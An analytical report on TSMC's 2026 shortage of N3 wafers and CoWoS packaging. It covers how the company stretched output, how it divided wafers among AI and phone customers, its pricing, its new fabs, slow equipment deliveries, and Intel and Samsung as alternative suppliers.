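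Some companies faced several limits at once. In February 2026, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, cited power, land and supply chains when describing his worries about capacity, according to Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity*.

B could rent A's empty space or sell A its spare chips, but this takes time because the racks have to suit the building's power and cooling, and the companies may be competitors. B also has a reason to keep ordering chips while others sit in storage, because if its next building will be ready in a year, it has to reserve chips now.

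If a customer without enough power delays an order, Nvidia and Broadcom can offer the chips to a customer that has enough, so a power shortage at some customers would not necessarily reduce what the two companies asked TSMC to make.

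## How TSMC stretched and divided its output in 2026

In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its revenue would grow by close to 30% that year. By October it expected about 44%, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, which includes a Chinese transcript of that month's earnings call. On 2025 revenue of $122 billion, the difference is about $17 billion. Yet C.C. Wei had said that capital spending in 2026 would add almost nothing to that year's output.

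Some of the $17 billion came from higher prices, and TSMC's forecasts are usually cautious, but its fabs were also busier than it had expected. In April the company named this and further cost cuts as the main reasons its first-quarter gross margin had beaten its forecast.

### Getting more wafers from existing fabs

TSMC said on each of its 2026 earnings calls that it was raising productivity, converting N5 equipment to N3, and sharing work among N7, N5 and N3.

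**Productivity.** A fab's stated capacity allows for the time machines spend under maintenance or waiting for wafers. Engineers can reduce these losses with better scheduling and faster processing. This needs no new cleanroom, but the gains are small, such as the 1% or 2% Wei credited to AI.

TSMC can convert an N5 line to N3 by adding or replacing some equipment and then testing the new process, because N5 and N3 use many of the same machines. The line produces less during the conversion, and it usually makes fewer wafers afterwards than it did before because an N3 wafer goes through more steps. TSMC was already converting lines in 2024, when it listed the cost as one of the factors reducing its profit margin, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2024 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

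The N3 fab can start more wafers if another fab takes over some of the wiring steps. A fab first builds the transistors on a wafer and then adds the layers of metal wiring that connect them. The upper layers are relatively coarse, so older machines can make them, but half-finished wafers then have to travel between fabs.

Fudzilla's *TSMC squeezes chip supply as AI giants fight for N3 capacity* (2025) reports JPMorgan analysts' estimates of what the last two methods would produce. The table adds Wei's productivity figure, applied to output of 160,000 N3 wafers a month. The last column uses 6.4 Rubin GPUs per wafer, the rate implied by the SemiAnalysis estimates.

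| Method | Extra N3 wafers a month | Equivalent in Rubin GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Converting N4 lines at Fab 18 in Tainan | 25,000 | 1.9 million |
| Running later N3 steps on idle N6 and N7 lines at Fab 14 | 5,000–10,000 | 0.4–0.8 million |
| Raising productivity by 1% to 2% | 1,600–3,200 | 0.1–0.2 million |

Conversion was therefore by far the most useful method. JPMorgan expected the second Arizona fab to add only 10,000 wafers a month at first, and not until early 2027.

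But conversion also has the biggest drawback, because N4 belongs to the N5 family that Nvidia uses for Blackwell. Each converted line makes more chips for Rubin and TPUs but fewer for Blackwell, which was still Nvidia's larger product. SemiWiki, a chip industry site, thought the trade made "complete sense" because N3 has higher margins and Samsung had reportedly fixed its problems at 5 and 4 nanometers. The point about margins was somewhat premature, since TSMC said in April that N3 would reach the company's average margin only in the second half of the year.

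Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to use more than 100% of its N3 capacity in the second half of 2026. This is possible because stated capacity is a planning figure rather than a physical maximum, and work done in other fabs adds to N3 output but not to the N3 fab's own capacity.

TSMC is also closing two old fabs to reuse their space. Fab 2 processes 6-inch wafers, and Fab 5 processes 8-inch wafers and makes gallium nitride chips. TSMC said in April that it would use the space to support "leading-edge applications", but did not say which. Packaging is a likely use, since its wiring is much coarser than a processor's and can be made in a less clean room.

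In January an analyst asked about Taiwanese reports that TSMC would convert its 8-inch plants, and some older 12-inch lines, to packaging. TSMC confirmed only that it was reducing its 6-inch and 8-inch capacity. A summary on the investment site Rallies, *Google Slashes 2026 TPU Target 25% Due to Taiwan Semiconductor CoWoS Bottleneck*, says converted 8-inch plants will raise CoWoS output by 40%. It gives no date for the increase and does not name its source, so the figure is not reliable.

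### How many N3 wafers TSMC made

The main estimates of TSMC's N3 capacity come from JPMorgan and from Commercial Times, a Taiwanese newspaper.

| Date | Estimate | N3 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Nvidia's reported request to TSMC (JPMorgan) | 160,000 |
| November 2025 | Most that TSMC was likely to reach by the end of 2026 (JPMorgan) | 140,000–145,000 |
| June 2026 | Capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (Commercial Times) | 160,000–175,000 |

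The June figure comes from *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026). Its headline gives only the top of the range, 175,000.

If both estimates are right and count the same thing, TSMC passed JPMorgan's limit at least half a year early. JPMorgan expected conversion and shared work to add 30,000 to 35,000 wafers a month. Subtracting that increase from its forecast suggests TSMC was making about 110,000 a month in November 2025, so it would have had to add 50,000 to 65,000 in about seven months to reach 160,000 to 175,000.

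The two sources may be counting different things. Capacity can mean what the installed machines could produce, while JPMorgan was forecasting output. They may also differ in how they count wafers that pass through other fabs. Or TSMC may have converted more lines than JPMorgan expected, and sooner.

As a rough check, the table combines TSMC's reported revenue with each node's share of wafer revenue. The indexes assume that wafer revenue grew at the same rate as total revenue.

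| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue (US$ billion) | 33.7 | 35.9 | 40.2 | 46.7 |
| N3 share of wafer revenue | 28% | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| N5 share of wafer revenue | 35% | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| N3 revenue (Q4 2025 = 100) | 100 | 95 | 128 | 163 |
| N5 revenue (Q4 2025 = 100) | 100 | 110 | 112 | 111 |

N3 revenue rose by about 63% in three quarters. If prices rose 10%, TSMC sold about 48% more N3 wafers (1.63 / 1.10 = 1.48). Starting from 110,000 a month, that gives about 163,000. The result is 156,000 if prices rose 15%, and 180,000 if they did not rise at all. Wafers take months to process, so third-quarter sales mostly reflect wafers that TSMC started around the time of the Commercial Times estimate.

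This supports the June figure and suggests that JPMorgan's forecast was too low, but it is not proof, because the starting point of 110,000 is an inference. The table also slightly overstates the growth in wafer revenue, because packaging revenue was growing faster than the rest of the business.

The first-quarter dip looks odd for a node that was supposed to be full, but seasonal phone sales explain part of it. TSMC also said its inventory had risen partly because of strong N3 demand, which suggests that many wafers were still in production at the end of March and that TSMC sold them later.

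N5 revenue stayed roughly level after the first quarter, even though TSMC was converting N5 equipment. TSMC may have made up for the lost lines by getting more output from the remaining ones or by charging more.

On the July call, Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs recalled that TSMC had shown combined N3 and N5 capacity growing by about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, which would triple it in five years (1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05). Wei said the figure was now "bigger". TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박 (2026), *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*.

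### How much packaging TSMC could do

CoWoS capacity was about 35,000 wafers a month in 2024, and Deloitte analysts expected it to reach 70,000 by the end of 2025, according to longyield's *TSMC at the Center of the AI Boom*. That matches TSMC's own plan to double capacity in 2025.

TSMC has given no capacity figure for 2026. If it kept to the 60% yearly growth it planned in 2024, it would reach about 112,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Its packaging revenue suggests growth at least roughly that fast. Advanced packaging brought in slightly over 10% of revenue in 2025, or about $12 billion to $13 billion, and TSMC expected a low-teens percentage in 2026. Based on the total revenue it forecast in October, that share would be very roughly $20 billion to $25 billion.

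Packaging remained in short supply despite this growth, partly because accelerators were getting larger. Wei said in October that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the size of the largest area a lithography machine can print at once (858 square millimeters). Such a package covers 4,290 square millimeters, the area of a square about 65 mm on each side. Only 12 squares of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer, compared with about 26 squares of half the area. If every customer moved from the smaller size to the larger one, TSMC would need more than twice as many CoWoS wafers to package the same number of accelerators.

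Larger packages might also help explain why packaging seemed to be easing in March but was very tight in July. TSMC would need more packaging capacity if it made more N3 wafers than it had planned its packaging lines for, and more still if customers put the dies in larger packages.

### Who got the wafers

SemiAnalysis forecast that AI chips would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Those shares include the central processors and networking chips in AI servers as well as accelerators.

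TSMC's revenue moved in the same direction, though the company doesn't publish a comparable split. High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators, server chips and PC processors, grew from about $18.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 (55% of revenue) to about $31.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (68%). Smartphone revenue fell from $10.8 billion to $9.8 billion over the same period, with a low of $8.8 billion in the second quarter. The two businesses diverged too much for seasonal phone sales to be the main cause.

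Memory had become so expensive that phone makers had to raise prices or accept lower profits. In January, Macquarie forecast that smartphone sales would fall by 11.6% in 2026, according to Longport. In March, Chiam and colleagues wrote that Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek had placed orders expecting slight growth, and that the industry would probably have to cut those orders.

If N3 orders for phones fell by the same 11.6%, TSMC could give about 51,000 of the year's 437,000 phone wafers to other customers. At the SemiAnalysis rates, those wafers would be enough for roughly 300,000 Rubin GPUs or 700,000 TPU v7 chips. The GPUs would use about a gigawatt of data center capacity.

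The real number was probably lower, because N3 phone chips go mainly into expensive models. Wei said in January that buyers of such phones cared less about memory prices and that he still had to find "a lot of wafers" for phone customers too. In April he said the market had softened slightly but high-end phones were still doing better.

Phone makers also freed N3 capacity by moving their newest processors to N2. N2's share of wafer revenue rose from 3% in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third, while smartphone revenue rose 10%. Chiam and colleagues thought that phone makers had already planned much of this move, but that the N3 shortage was speeding it up. Phone makers that could neither get enough N3 capacity nor move to N2 would have to sell their older chips for longer.

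The forecast for 2027 leaves little capacity for other customers. If TSMC makes 1.8 million N3 wafers in 2026 and 25% more in 2027, it would make 2.25 million in 2027.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers | 1.8 million | 2.25 million |
| AI chips' share | 60% | 86% |
| Wafers for AI chips | 1.08 million | 1.94 million |
| Wafers for phones, PCs and other uses | 720,000 | 315,000 |

Phones, PCs and other products would lose more than half of their N3 wafers even though total output grew.

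**Apple and Nvidia.** In January, unnamed sources told Culpium that Apple was having to fight for capacity. In September, supply-chain sources said that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced processes and packaging, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) in the trade publication Digitimes. Both accounts may be accurate, since Apple could lose its special status and still be one of TSMC's two most important customers, especially if it was among the first to use N2.

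The same Digitimes article reported that TSMC was adjusting its allocations and had given more N3 capacity to Annapurna, Amazon's chip unit, because Amazon had finished designing more AI chips. The headline also mentions MediaTek and TPUs. MediaTek is best known for phone chips but reportedly works with Google on some TPU versions. If MediaTek orders those chips from TSMC, some of Google's demand would go through MediaTek rather than Broadcom. Broadcom's allocation could then shrink even if Google's total did not.

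None of this eased the overall shortage. In October, 郑 reported that Wei still saw a large gap between supply and demand and could not say whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests. TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027.

### How TSMC ranks customers and sets prices

TSMC says it does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites" among its customers. SemiAnalysis calls TSMC a "kingmaker" and says it gave AI companies clear priority over consumer electronics makers in 2026.

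These descriptions conflict less than they appear to, because TSMC could treat Nvidia and Broadcom equally while giving more wafers to AI as a whole. It has good commercial reasons to favor AI. Accelerators earn TSMC more money per chip because they have large dies and complex packages. AI companies also plan their purchases years ahead and account for most of TSMC's growth.

In July, when an analyst asked which types of AI chip would grow fastest, Wei said TSMC was working with customers to allocate wafers in a way that would "balance" central processors, GPUs and other accelerators. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, for example, needs 36 Vera central processors as well as 72 GPUs. If TSMC used every available N3 wafer for GPUs, Nvidia would have GPUs it could not build into racks.

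Ordering early also helps customers secure capacity. By November 2025, the largest customers had reserved most of the N3 capacity, which left very little for smaller ones, such as designers of cryptocurrency mining chips.

Customers can also pay to move ahead in the queue. According to JPMorgan, some were paying up to twice the normal price for "hot runs", which TSMC processes before other wafers. These made up about 10% of production. Hot runs add no capacity, so other customers' wafers wait longer. If the estimate is right, TSMC's equal treatment of customers does not extend to delivery times.

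Ordinary price increases were much smaller. In November 2025, JPMorgan considered a rise of 6% to 10% on advanced nodes in 2026. By June, Sohail expected a 15% increase for N3. TSMC calls its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic". In July, just after TSMC reported a gross margin of 67.7%, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory maker's 86% and would be happy with 68%.

A 15% increase in TSMC's prices would do little to reduce AI demand. If TSMC's chips account for at most about $2 billion of a $50 billion, one-gigawatt project, the increase would add at most about $300 million, or 0.6% of the project's cost. Even if their share were twice as large, the project would cost only 1.2% more. A company that is losing customers for lack of computing power would readily pay this.

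Phone makers would feel the same increase much more, because their customers already faced higher prices due to memory. TSMC would therefore have to raise prices enormously to balance supply and demand for AI chips, and if it charged everyone the same, it would drive away many of its other customers first. This helps explain why it rations wafers instead. Very high prices would also be against TSMC's own interest, because they would encourage customers to fund the development of a rival foundry.

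TSMC's tone became more assertive during the year. In June, *AI hands foundries pricing power* (Chen, 2026) reported that AI was tightening capacity for older chips as well as advanced ones. In October, supply-chain sources thought the main message of TSMC's earnings call was how openly the company now asserted its bargaining power, according to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026). TSMC could not fill its existing orders, but Wei said on the call that it had no intention of leaving business to others.

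### Whether chips for China used the same capacity

When news came that the United States would license exports of H200 GPUs to China, Nvidia asked Amkor to package them, according to Chiam and colleagues. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which TSMC makes on a process in the N5 family, so its production did not use the N3 lines that Rubin and Google's newest TPUs needed. Together with the use of Amkor for packaging, this is the best argument that sales to China took little capacity from other customers.

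The counterargument is that N5-class lines were valuable too. Nvidia still needed them for Blackwell, and TSMC could have converted more of them to N3. An H200 has one large processor die, while a Blackwell GPU has two. At the 42 working dies per wafer assumed earlier, a million H200s would take about 24,000 wafers, enough for half a million Blackwell GPUs. H200s also need high-bandwidth memory, which was scarce.

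Sending the packaging to Amkor only partly answers this objection, because Amkor could have used the same lines for other accelerators. That would have been especially useful by July, when TSMC's packaging shortage was limiting its customers.

The size of the effect depends on how many new H200s TSMC made. Nvidia could have built some H200s from dies it already had in stock, which would not have taken wafers from other chips in 2026. On balance, H200s for China competed directly with Blackwell GPUs for customers elsewhere. They competed with Rubin and TPUs only indirectly, through memory, packaging and the N5 lines that TSMC might otherwise have converted.

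### What the shortage meant for Google and smaller AI companies

Google cut its 2026 production target for TPUs from 4 million to 3 million because it could not get enough CoWoS packaging, according to the Rallies summary, which does not identify the original report. The summary mentions stock trading on January 2, so it probably dates from early January 2026, shortly before The Information reported Broadcom's requests. A shortage of TPU packaging would give Broadcom an obvious reason to keep asking TSMC for more capacity.

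According to the same summary, Nvidia had secured more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity through 2027. If a CoWoS wafer holds 12 to 26 TPU packages, a million TPUs would need about 38,000 to 83,000 wafers, or 3,200 to 6,900 a month. That is 5% to 10% of the monthly capacity Deloitte expected TSMC to have at the end of 2025. A fairly small part of Nvidia's allocation would have been enough to prevent the cut.

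Besides packaging, a shortage of N3 wafers may also have contributed to the lower target. A million TPUs would need about 73,000 of these wafers at the SemiAnalysis rate. Despite the lower target, Chiam and colleagues still expected a very large increase in TPU shipments when they wrote in March.

Still, the missing chips would have mattered, because Google's reported cut was about as large as its biggest outside order, which was from Anthropic for up to a million TPUs.

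Cloud companies then had to ration the chips they received. Microsoft and others diverted GPUs to their own teams and their largest customers, and startups had to compete for the remaining servers at higher prices, according to The Information's *Microsoft Tightens Grip on GPUs, Pressuring AI Customers*. Even well-funded startups had trouble, including some backed by Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz. Hemant Taneja of General Catalyst, another investor, asked founders in a survey whether they could get enough computing power.

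Cloud companies have sensible reasons to favor large customers, which sign longer contracts and are easier to plan for. But favoring them can turn a small chip shortage into a severe one for startups. Suppose a cloud company expects 100 GPUs and has promised 80 to its own teams and its largest customers. If it receives only 90 and keeps those promises, smaller customers get 10 instead of 20, so a 10% shortfall for the company becomes a 50% shortfall for them.

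Startups could not easily turn to older chips, because rents for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs were rising too. Large AI developers were also short of computing power. Chiam and colleagues wrote that Anthropic added $6 billion in annualized revenue in February 2026, and that a shortage of computing power kept it from adding more.

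## New factories and rival manufacturers through December 2026

Existing fabs could not produce enough to end the shortage, so in 2026 TSMC raised its capital budget and added fabs for N3, a node it would normally have stopped expanding. But none of the new N3 fabs was due to start volume production before 2027. C.C. Wei told customers at a ceremony in Arizona on December 4 that he had no more wafers for them.

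### What TSMC decided to build

By January, TSMC had moved volume production at its second Arizona fab forward to the second half of 2027. It had not yet chosen a technology for its second fab in Japan.

On April 16, TSMC announced that it would expand N3 after all. It planned a new N3 fab in Tainan, and the second fabs in Arizona and Japan would also use N3. When an analyst asked which products justified the change, Wei cited AI and other high-performance computing.

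The decision casts doubt on TechSpot's January claim that TSMC was converting a plant in Japan to 2-nanometer production. TSMC normally reserves its land in Taiwan for its newest node because production engineers there can work closely with its research teams.

The April plan added less than three entirely new fabs would have. TSMC had already completed the Arizona building and planned a second fab in Japan. In Tainan, volume production was due in the first half of 2027, less than 15 months after the announcement. That is too soon for a fab begun in April, so TSMC had probably started this one earlier and may have intended it for N2. If so, some of the new N3 capacity replaced planned N2 capacity.

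In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. It also announced another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the total there to $265 billion. The additional money was for packaging plants and fabs making N2 and newer nodes, so it would not add N3 capacity. Wei said it would probably pay for four or more plants, including packaging, and that the schedule would depend on the market. The Arizona total is more than four times TSMC's 2026 capital budget, so it will take many years to spend.

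On October 15, TSMC announced another N3 fab in Tainan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, according to 张. TSMC also expected to more than double its yearly N2 capacity in 2027. 张's summary of the call puts the number of projects under construction worldwide at nearly 25, but in the transcript in the same article the figure is nearly 20 fabs. The lower number fits better with TSMC's plans for 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

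TSMC raised its sales forecast again in October but left its capital spending budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

| Earnings call | 2026 capital budget (US$ billion) | Forecast revenue growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 | 52–56 | Close to 30% |
| April 16 | Toward the high end of 52–56 | Above 30% |
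| July 16 | 60–64 | Slightly above 40% |
| October 15 | 60–64 | About 44% |

The budget rose roughly in line with sales. TSMC's revenue was $122 billion in 2025, so the January forecast implied about $159 billion for 2026 and the October forecast about $176 billion. The midpoint of the budget was 34% of expected revenue in January and 35% in October, almost the same share as in 2024 and 2025 but well below the 54% of 2021. By this measure TSMC did not invest more aggressively during 2026, which supports Ben Thompson's argument that it underbuilds. However, revenue was growing unusually fast, and TSMC could buy only as many machines as its suppliers made.

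TSMC may not spend its full $60 billion budget. It spent $11.1 billion in the first quarter, $15.7 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third, or $40.6 billion in total. It would have to spend the remaining $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 24% more than in the second quarter, the highest so far. If it falls short, late equipment deliveries would be a likely reason.

TSMC said in October that it was too early to give a budget for 2027. Goldman Sachs forecast $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, while the average forecast in a Bloomberg survey was $75 billion, according to 张.

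### When the new fabs will produce chips

The last column of the table adds the one to two years that Wei said a new fab needs to ramp up.

| Fab | Node | Start of volume production | Full production |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Tainan fab announced in April | N3 | First half of 2027 | First half of 2028 to first half of 2029 |
| Second Arizona fab | N3 | Third quarter of 2027 | Third quarter of 2028 to third quarter of 2029 |
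| New Tainan fab announced in October | N3 | First half of 2028 | First half of 2029 to first half of 2030 |
| Second Japanese fab | N3 | 2028 | 2029 to 2030 |
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung fabs | N2 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Several phases still ramping up in October 2026 |
| First A14 production | A14 | 2028 | 2029 to 2030 |
| Fifth Arizona fab | A14 planned for its campus | Not announced | Not announced |

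TSMC has not said how many wafers the four N3 fabs will make. If each eventually makes 20,000 to 30,000 a month, together they would add 80,000 to 120,000 to the existing 160,000 to 175,000, an increase of 46% to 75%. At the SemiAnalysis rate of about 46,000 wafers per gigawatt, the extra wafers would supply 21 to 31 gigawatts of Rubin systems a year if TSMC used them all for that purpose. That is about as much as OpenAI's three chip agreements of 2025 combined, but most of it would come after 2027.

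Opening N3 fabs this late is also risky. The Japanese fab will open about six years after TSMC began making N3 chips in volume in late 2022. If TSMC writes off the equipment over five years, it will need N3 orders until about 2033. On the April call, Haas Liu of Bank of America noted that some of the original N3 equipment would be fully written off by 2027. Wendell Huang, the finance chief, said that margins on a node are generally very high after that. The new fabs won't reach that point until the 2030s. TSMC could reduce the risk by refitting them for a newer node, as it is doing with its N5 lines.

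TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4 without giving a production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). President Donald Trump said at the ceremony that the fab would make the world's first 1.4-nanometer chips, ifeng's *台积电美国第五座晶圆厂奠基* (2026) reported. That is very unlikely, because TSMC plans to start volume production of these chips, which it calls A14, in 2028, and at Wei's pace a fab begun in December 2026 would not be complete until the end of 2028 at the earliest. TSMC also normally introduces new nodes in Taiwan.

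Trump also said that TSMC's American investment would reach $365 billion. TSMC told Reuters that the $100 billion Wei had mentioned on stage was the sum announced in July, so the total was still $265 billion. The plans for this money are not settled. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) describes plans for six to more than 10 logic fabs, along with packaging plants and a research center.

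### The shortage from June to December

In January, Wei said that TSMC's wafers were the bottleneck. After the company's shareholders' meeting in June, he told reporters that "we are trying not to become the bottleneck," according to Wang. He called supply only "a little bit tight" that month, but six weeks later he said the capacity gap was far larger than outsiders imagined, as TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況* (2026) reported. TSMC's sales do not suggest that the shortage grew that much in six weeks, so Wei's choice of words is a poor guide to its size.

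By September, customers were short of N2 as well as N3 and CoWoS packaging, according to Chen. Phone makers that moved to N2 freed N3 wafers for AI chips, but TSMC could not fully supply N2 either.

In October, Asian chip stocks were falling because investors doubted that AI companies could keep paying for new data centers. TSMC responded that it had seen no sign of weaker demand, 박 reported. It had checked the cloud companies' finances, construction and power supply and found more demand than it could meet. It had also sent teams to the United States to inspect data-center construction and power.

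Inspecting the sites gives TSMC better evidence of demand than customers' forecasts do, because a company is unlikely to put up a building just to get more wafers. But like TSMC's earlier checks, inspections reveal little about demand in 2029 and later.

In November, Taiwanese chip designers were receiving notices of foundry price increases that would take effect in early 2027, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). Some TSMC customers might also have to pay in advance, which is much harder for a small chip designer than for Nvidia.

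On December 4, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) suggested that Broadcom was still asking for more capacity. But the article gives no quotation or source for its headline claim and is mainly about shortages of optical components, circuit boards and packaging.

Remarks at the Arizona ceremony that day are better evidence of the shortage. Wei opened his speech by telling customers, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you," according to TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026), which quotes a recording. A few minutes later, AMD's Lisa Su said that she could not leave the stage without asking him for more.

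Broadcom's public request there is less certain. *科技巨頭爭搶晶圓產能* (何, 2026) reported that Hock Tan and Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, also asked for capacity at the event, but it quoted only Su. The article relied on a South Korean newspaper's account of a Taiwanese report. It also said that Broadcom had become one of TSMC's three largest customers over the previous three years because it designs AI chips for Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Given that growth, Broadcom very likely wanted more wafers even if Tan did not ask for them in Phoenix.

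TSMC's October revenue was NT$587 billion, about 60% more than a year earlier and 18% above the monthly average for the third quarter. Some investors doubted that demand would stay so strong, and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index had recently fallen 6.4% on fears of an AI slowdown. But in early December TSMC was still selling far more than a year before, and customers wanted more than it could make.

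### Slow deliveries of equipment

Wei blamed TSMC's equipment suppliers, which he said he had invited to the ceremony "because they did not give us enough tools." He pointed out executives from ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research in the audience and told customers to pressure them instead of TSMC. People laughed, but he ended more seriously by saying that the suppliers "continue to be short of delivery."

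The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam make machines that deposit thin films, and Lam also makes machines that etch them. A fab needs all of these machines, so one late delivery can delay a line that is otherwise ready.

In July, Wendell Huang said TSMC did not foresee "any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans" because it worked with its suppliers well in advance. By October, he was describing equipment supply as tight.

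ASML said in October that its planned supply of machines would fall short of customers' needs in 2027 and 2028, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Elfogyott a TSMC szabad gyártási kapacitása* (2026). Reuters reported the same month that ASML was trying to assemble its machines faster, according to TechSpot.

HardverFokusz.hu also gives figures for the suppliers' unfilled orders. ASML had a backlog of €38.8 billion at the end of 2025. Applied Materials had one of $15 billion at the end of its 2025 fiscal year, $7.1 billion of it in chipmaking systems. Lam had $2.66 billion in deferred revenue in September 2026. These figures are weaker evidence than ASML's statement, because a large backlog does not mean deliveries are late. ASML's and Applied's figures also predate TSMC's increase in orders in 2026.

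Part of the problem was that TSMC had underestimated its own equipment needs. At the SEMICON Taiwan trade show in September, a TSMC senior vice president said that AI demand had nearly doubled the company's equipment forecast within six months, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report. For every 100 machines that TSMC had forecast at the end of 2025 it would need in 2026, it forecast 150 in the first quarter and 190 in July.

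A supplier that had planned to make 100 machines for TSMC, then managed to make a third more, could deliver 133, well above the original request but only 70% of what TSMC wanted by July. The suppliers would be left with idle factories if orders fell, so they had the same reason to be careful with TSMC's requests as TSMC had with Nvidia's and Broadcom's.

The equipment forecast rose by 90%, but the midpoint of TSMC's 2026 capital budget rose only 15% between January and July. The two are not directly comparable, because the budget also pays for buildings and some of the machines may have been for delivery after 2026. The gap could also have arisen if TSMC wanted many machines that its suppliers could not deliver that year.

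Wei's explanation accounts for only part of the shortage. In October the new Tainan fab was on schedule and the second Arizona fab was slightly early, so slow deliveries had not delayed the fabs TSMC had announced, but had probably limited how much capacity it could add beyond those plans. In March, Chiam and colleagues had said that TSMC could not make more N3 wafers because it lacked cleanroom space, which it could have built earlier if it had not cut its spending in 2023. Wei was also speaking to several customers who wanted more wafers than he could give them, so it suited him to direct their complaints elsewhere.

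### Whether Intel or Samsung could make the wafers

In January, Thompson argued that only competition from another foundry would persuade TSMC to add capacity. When asked about Intel on TSMC's earnings call that month, Wei estimated that moving a product to a new technology takes three to five years, including the ramp-up.

By that estimate, a customer that decided to move a product in January 2026 would reach full production between January 2029 and January 2031. A fab that TSMC began building that month would take just as long. All four new N3 fabs were due to start production before then, so a customer that left TSMC because of the 2026 shortage could wait longer than one that stayed.

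This argument is much weaker for future products. A company that designs its next accelerator for a new TSMC node spends two to three years on it anyway. If it designs the chip for Intel from the start, it loses only the extra time that Intel's technology requires. Wei's figures are good evidence that Intel and Samsung could not take over orders for Rubin GPUs or current TPUs in 2026, but not that either company will be unable to win orders for chips due in 2029. A customer that began working with either in 2024 could reach full production there as early as 2027.

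Customers also have to consider yield, especially for large dies. A simple model assumes that defects fall randomly across the wafer:

yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die. The defect rates in the table are illustrative and do not come from any foundry. The lowest rate gives the 70% yield assumed earlier for Rubin.

| Defects per square centimeter | Yield of a 1 cm² phone die | Yield of an 8.58 cm² accelerator die | Working accelerator dies per wafer |
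|---|---|---|---|
| 0.042 | 96% | 70% | 42 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 42% | 25 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 18% | 11 |

At 0.2 defects per square centimeter, a phone company still gets more than four-fifths of its chips, while an accelerator designer loses most of its own. The designer can reduce this loss by switching off faulty parts or dividing the processor into smaller dies, but a foundry with a less mature process is still better suited to small chips than to the largest accelerators.

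Intel and Samsung could therefore help Nvidia and Broadcom by making other companies' chips. If phone and PC companies moved some products to these rivals, TSMC would have more wafers for accelerators. For example, each N5-class order that went to Samsung would make it easier for TSMC to convert another line to N3.

In July, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked Wei about Samsung's large profits from memory and the American government's support for Intel. Wei acknowledged these advantages but said that technology, manufacturing and customers' trust would decide the competition, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. In June, he had dismissed concerns that South Korea would overtake Taiwan in AI supply.

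TSMC's market share so far supports him. It had 75% of the global foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, according to 何. But a company can have a large share because its customers have no alternative, and they may leave once one appears.

The equipment shortage also makes Thompson's solution less useful in the short run. Intel and Samsung need EUV machines from ASML too. If they order more to take on TSMC's unmet demand, they join the same queue, and the industry cannot make more advanced chips until ASML builds more machines. Intel and Samsung can help sooner only if they have equipment they are not fully using. In the longer run, large orders from three foundries instead of one might give ASML more confidence to expand.

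### Moving the packaging

Packaging is easier to move because the processor die is already finished. The customer has to redesign and test the package, and may have to change the connections at the edge of the die, but doesn't have to lay out the processor again for another foundry's process. Intel's EMIB joins dies with small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate, while CoWoS uses a single large base.

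TSMC has less reason to resist this kind of competition because it still sells the wafers, which account for most of its capital spending. Wei welcomed such competition in July when an analyst asked about EMIB-T, a newer version of Intel's method.

The competitors may have trouble with the largest packages. Wei said in October that he believed only TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. An analyst then asked whether TSMC would step in if a competitor failed to deliver. Wei did not answer directly, but said TSMC's highest priority was getting its customers' products to market. The question suggests investors were already worried about customers who depended on other companies' packaging.

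TSMC is also developing packages nine and 14 times the maximum exposure size. If square, the larger package would measure about 110 mm per side, and only three would fit on a 300 mm wafer, compared with 12 of the current size. TSMC plans to control the cost with a method called CoPoS, which wastes less space by using rectangular panels instead of round wafers. Until CoPoS is ready, customers will have a reason to try other suppliers.

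### Orders moved and plans under discussion

The best-documented moves of AI chip work away from TSMC are in packaging.

| Work | Company other than TSMC | Stage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's H200 GPUs for China | Amkor | Packaging | Moved |
| Some Amazon and Google accelerators | Intel, using EMIB | Packaging | Adoption under way in March 2026, to different degrees; volumes not published |
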